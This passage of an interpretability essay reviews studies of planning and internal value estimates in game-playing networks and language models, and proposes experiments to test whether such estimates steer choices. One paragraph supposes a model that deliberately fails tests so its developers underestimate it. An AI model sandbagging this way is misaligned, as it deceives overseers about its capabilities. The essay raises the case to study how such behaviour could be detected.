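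Of all the experiments on these game-playing networks, this one comes closest to editing an evaluation and getting sensible new behavior. The edited network plays more boldly and mostly better. But the researchers chose the direction by its effect on the network's final move probabilities, so the edit may make certain types of move more or less likely without changing how the network rates the positions they lead to.

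The network also has a value function that could have corrected the mistake. When given the positions after the correct move and the mistaken one as separate inputs, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. The policy chooses a move before the network receives those positions, so it can't use these ratings. An external search feeds the positions to the network, and with enough search the complete engine finds the solutions.

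When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so training would have favored the solution over a safe move in these positions. But such positions are rare, and a preference for safety is sensible in most games. Training a policy to match a value-guided search therefore produced a mixture of look-ahead and habit, and in unusual positions the habit could override the look-ahead.

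### Planning ahead in text

The best-known example of planning inside a language model involves rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the activations contained candidate endings such as "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word, it often wrote a line leading up to that word instead.

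The planned word works like a small goal because the model chooses earlier words that make it fit, and it can do this even when an edit substitutes a word it had not planned. The presence of two candidate words at once also suggests that the model chooses between possible continuations. But the edit changed the planned word, as the edits in Sokoban changed the route. It did not reveal a rating that made the model prefer "rabbit" in the first place, and the goal lasts for only one line.

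### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues looked for longer plans, and the beliefs behind them, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance.

An object that only looked useful did change the model's behaviour. In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71% of attempts there, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest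 that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress that association. This resembles Leela's preference for safety, because in both cases the model still favours something that usually helps in situations where it doesn't.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. Just before the model began its written reasoning, a probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39% on mazes of the same size, so the activations contain the information but not in a simple form. The decoded map placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but missed many of the walls. After the reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model no longer needed the whole map once it had chosen a move.

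On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from the model's imprecise representation of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. About 87% of the model's moves fit the real maze, slightly more than fit the decoded one. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 61–87% were right in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. In those cases the probe was probably wrong, because the model evidently had better information than the map showed. With only four possible moves, a map with random errors would also explain some of the model's mistakes by chance. A fairer test would compare the decoded maps with equally inaccurate maps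 that aren't derived from the model.

The plans were short. A decoder that had to name all of the coming moves at once got the next one right 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for getting the next five moves all right was 7%, and it came from before the reasoning. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low to suggest that a full route was planned. The reasoning seems to improve the plan for the next move at the expense of the longer plan.

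The 66% also shows how much a probe can miss. By the end of its reasoning, the model has nearly always chosen its next move, so an ideal probe would score close to 100%. The poor results for longer plans could mean that the model has no long plan, or that it stores one somewhere the probe didn't cover. It may not need to store a plan, because it can write a new one at each step.

Another probe estimated how many steps remained to the goal, with an average error of about three. In this maze, that distance is almost the same as a value function, because being closer is always better. This is the study's only sign that the model evaluates its situation. The probe covered only the current position, and nobody tested whether the model uses the distance information.

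### What patching the maze showed

To test whether a model's activations cause its choice of move, Arghal and colleagues moved either the player or the goal in small mazes so that the correct move changed, then patched activations from the altered maze into the original run. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but patching every layer at once always did. In a control where both mazes had the same correct move, patching left the output unchanged in all 144 cases, so it hadn't simply damaged the model.

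Patching every layer succeeds, but this doesn't show where the goal is or how the model uses it. Replacing all the activations for the maze text gives the rest of the model almost exactly what it would have received from the other maze. Replacing all of them at the point just before the answer inserts the other run's answer.

The patches that failed to change the move are more informative. If the model read the goal's location from only one layer, patching that layer should have changed the move. The location is probably copied across enough layers that changing one has no effect. An evaluation could be just as hard to edit, which would make it harder to test whether the evaluation steers the model.

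This study shows that the model represents its surroundings and, to a limited extent, its next few moves. The study provides weak evidence that the model computes an evaluation and no evidence that the evaluation causes its choice of move.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched more directly for an evaluation in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the temporal-difference method that trains some external value models. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and found that it worked about as well with fewer than 1% of them. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", though each is one number in the list that a layer passes on.

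Before the model starts its answer, the probe predicts only modestly well whether that answer will be correct. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe rated the first higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The same comparison gave 52% using the models' stated confidence and 62% using question length alone. By the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

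The researchers also looked for "dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They measured surprise as the change in the model's chance of success over a paragraph, estimating that chance by sampling continuations. A small set of activations predicted these changes. In the published examples, one of these activations peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Overall, the correlation was weak, averaging 0.28 across the layers of one model, even counting only jumps in the chance of success larger than 0.3.

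Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had already looked for such signals in Llama 3 70B while the model learned tasks from examples in its prompt (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

### What happens when researchers remove them

Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on competition mathematics. Its normal accuracy was 75.2%.

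| Layer | Value neurons removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing neurons that other methods picked as important did less damage on average. Removing value neurons from layer 2 also lowered scores on grade-school mathematics (from 93.0% to 52.8%) and science questions (from 82.2% to 66.2%), but hardly affected two tests of factual recall.

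These neurons are clearly important for reasoning, but it is less clear that their role is to evaluate. If the model used a low estimate as a sign that its approach was failing, removing the estimate should make it continue with bad approaches or abandon good ones. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown. The comparison with factual recall doesn't rule this out, because a long solution has more steps that can go wrong. If the damage caused a mistake in only 1% of steps, about half of all 70-step solutions would contain one, while a one-word answer would rarely be affected.

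Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They note that training the probe on different answers might change which neurons are selected, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. They also found that a surprise neuron later in the network lost its pattern when they removed value neurons from early layers, but they removed a large share of the activations (20%) in this test.

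The surprise signal improved accuracy when an outside program used it to choose among the model's outputs. At the end of each paragraph, the program had the model write four candidates and kept the one with the highest predicted surprise. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose among the four at random. The model's own activations replaced an external value model here, but this doesn't show that the model uses the signal without the program.

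### When a prediction of success becomes a goal

Value neurons might only register a prediction, as a thermometer registers temperature, or they might also influence the model's choices, as a thermostat controls a boiler. The prediction counts as part of a goal only if it makes the model more likely to take steps that raise it and less likely to take steps that lower it.

A language model could use a prediction of success for many other things, such as reporting a confidence level or setting the length of its reasoning. It might also need one just to predict text. A solution that contains a mistake is more likely to continue with a wrong answer, or with a remark like "that can't be right", so tracking how well the writer is doing helps even a model that only imitates writing.

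The same prediction can serve opposite goals. Suppose a model fails a test on purpose so that its developers underestimate it. Like an honest model, it has to predict which steps lead to a correct answer, but it uses the prediction to avoid them. Researchers would find accurate value neurons in both models. The two would differ in how the rest of the network responds to those neurons, much as the sign of $\beta$ distinguishes pursuit from avoidance in MEG.

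Some part of the network therefore has to use the prediction. The simplest mechanism would compare the estimates for two possible next steps and favor the higher one. Another would make the model drop its current approach and look for a different one when the estimate falls. The first mechanism needs an estimate for each option before the model commits to one, so finding an estimate for the current situation is not enough evidence for it.

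Xu and colleagues found some evidence about where these predictions come from by comparing a Qwen model that had not yet had reinforcement learning with two later models made from it. Each later model shared about 44% of its top value neurons with the original, compared with about 1% expected by chance. One of the later models, judging by its name, was trained with PPO and therefore alongside a value network. Its overlap with the original was almost the same as the other model's.

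So the ability to predict success was largely present before reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that this ability helps with predicting text. But the comparison only covers where the prediction is stored, and training could leave that unchanged while still changing how strongly the model acts on the prediction.

### Measuring whether the evaluation steers the model

Researchers could test whether a value model and search give a language model an inner evaluator by training several copies of one model on the same questions. The first copy would learn from correct answers alone, with no value network. The second would learn with a separate value network, as in PPO. The third would have a value function that shares most of the policy's layers, as in Leela. The fourth would learn to imitate answers selected by a value-guided search. Researchers would need several runs of each and would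 compare copies at similar accuracy, because a difference in skill could otherwise look like a difference in goals. They would test every copy, and the original model, with the outside search turned off.

The first measurement is whether a model holds an estimate of how often each of its options leads to success. The model could describe two approaches to a problem before choosing one. A probe would then read the activations at the end of each description and predict how often that approach succeeds. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on obvious clues, such as the length of the description.

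The next is how strongly the estimates affect the choice. For two approaches $a$ and $b$ with internal estimates $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, researchers would shift the estimates slightly, within their normal range, and fit

$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \beta_{\text{int}}\;\Delta\big(\hat v_a-\hat v_b\big).$$

This has the same form as the reweighting rule for outside search, except that $\beta_{\text{int}}$ measures how strongly the model's own estimate affects its choice. Suppose the model chooses each approach half the time before the edit, and the edit raises the estimate for $a$ by 0.2 relative to $b$. If $\beta_{\text{int}}$ is 0.5, the model now chooses $a$ 52% of the time. If training has raised $\beta_{\text{int}}$ to 10, it chooses $a$ 88% of the time. The edit should leave the model able to do the mathematics, so small shifts are better than setting neurons to zero. If the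 model makes more arithmetic mistakes afterward, the edit has affected something other than the estimate.

A high $\beta_{\text{int}}$ on familiar problems might reflect a narrow habit, such as writing "wait" whenever one signal drops. So the researchers would repeat the edits on kinds of task absent from training. If they lower the estimate for the model's current approach, the model should switch to another that could work, even one it has rarely used.

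Researchers could also plant a harmless error in the external value model, such as overrating solutions that use a diagram. If a trained copy's internal estimate also overrates diagrams, and shifting that estimate changes how often the copy draws them, the copy has adopted the value model's standard, including its error. If the estimate instead matches actual success, the copy has probably learned to predict its own results.

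These measurements would distinguish several outcomes that are easy to confuse. If $\beta_{\text{int}}$ rises only in the copies trained with a value function or search, those components helped create an evaluator that steers the model. If it rises equally in every copy, the more likely cause is reinforcement learning or further training in general. If the probe becomes more accurate but $\beta_{\text{int}}$ stays near zero, the model represents value more accurately but still doesn't use that representation to choose its actions. And if a copy finds good answers faster with no change in probe accuracy or $\beta_{\text{int}}$, it has probably learned the results of the search as habits.

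A finding of no effect would be the hardest to interpret, because Arghal and colleagues' 456 failed patches show how easily an edit can miss information the model uses. The researchers would first need to show that their edits work on a model built with an evaluator. They could train a small model to store a score for each option at a known location in its activations and to choose by that score. They could then test whether the same probes and edits, applied without using the known location, recover the built-in value of $\beta_{\text{int}}$.
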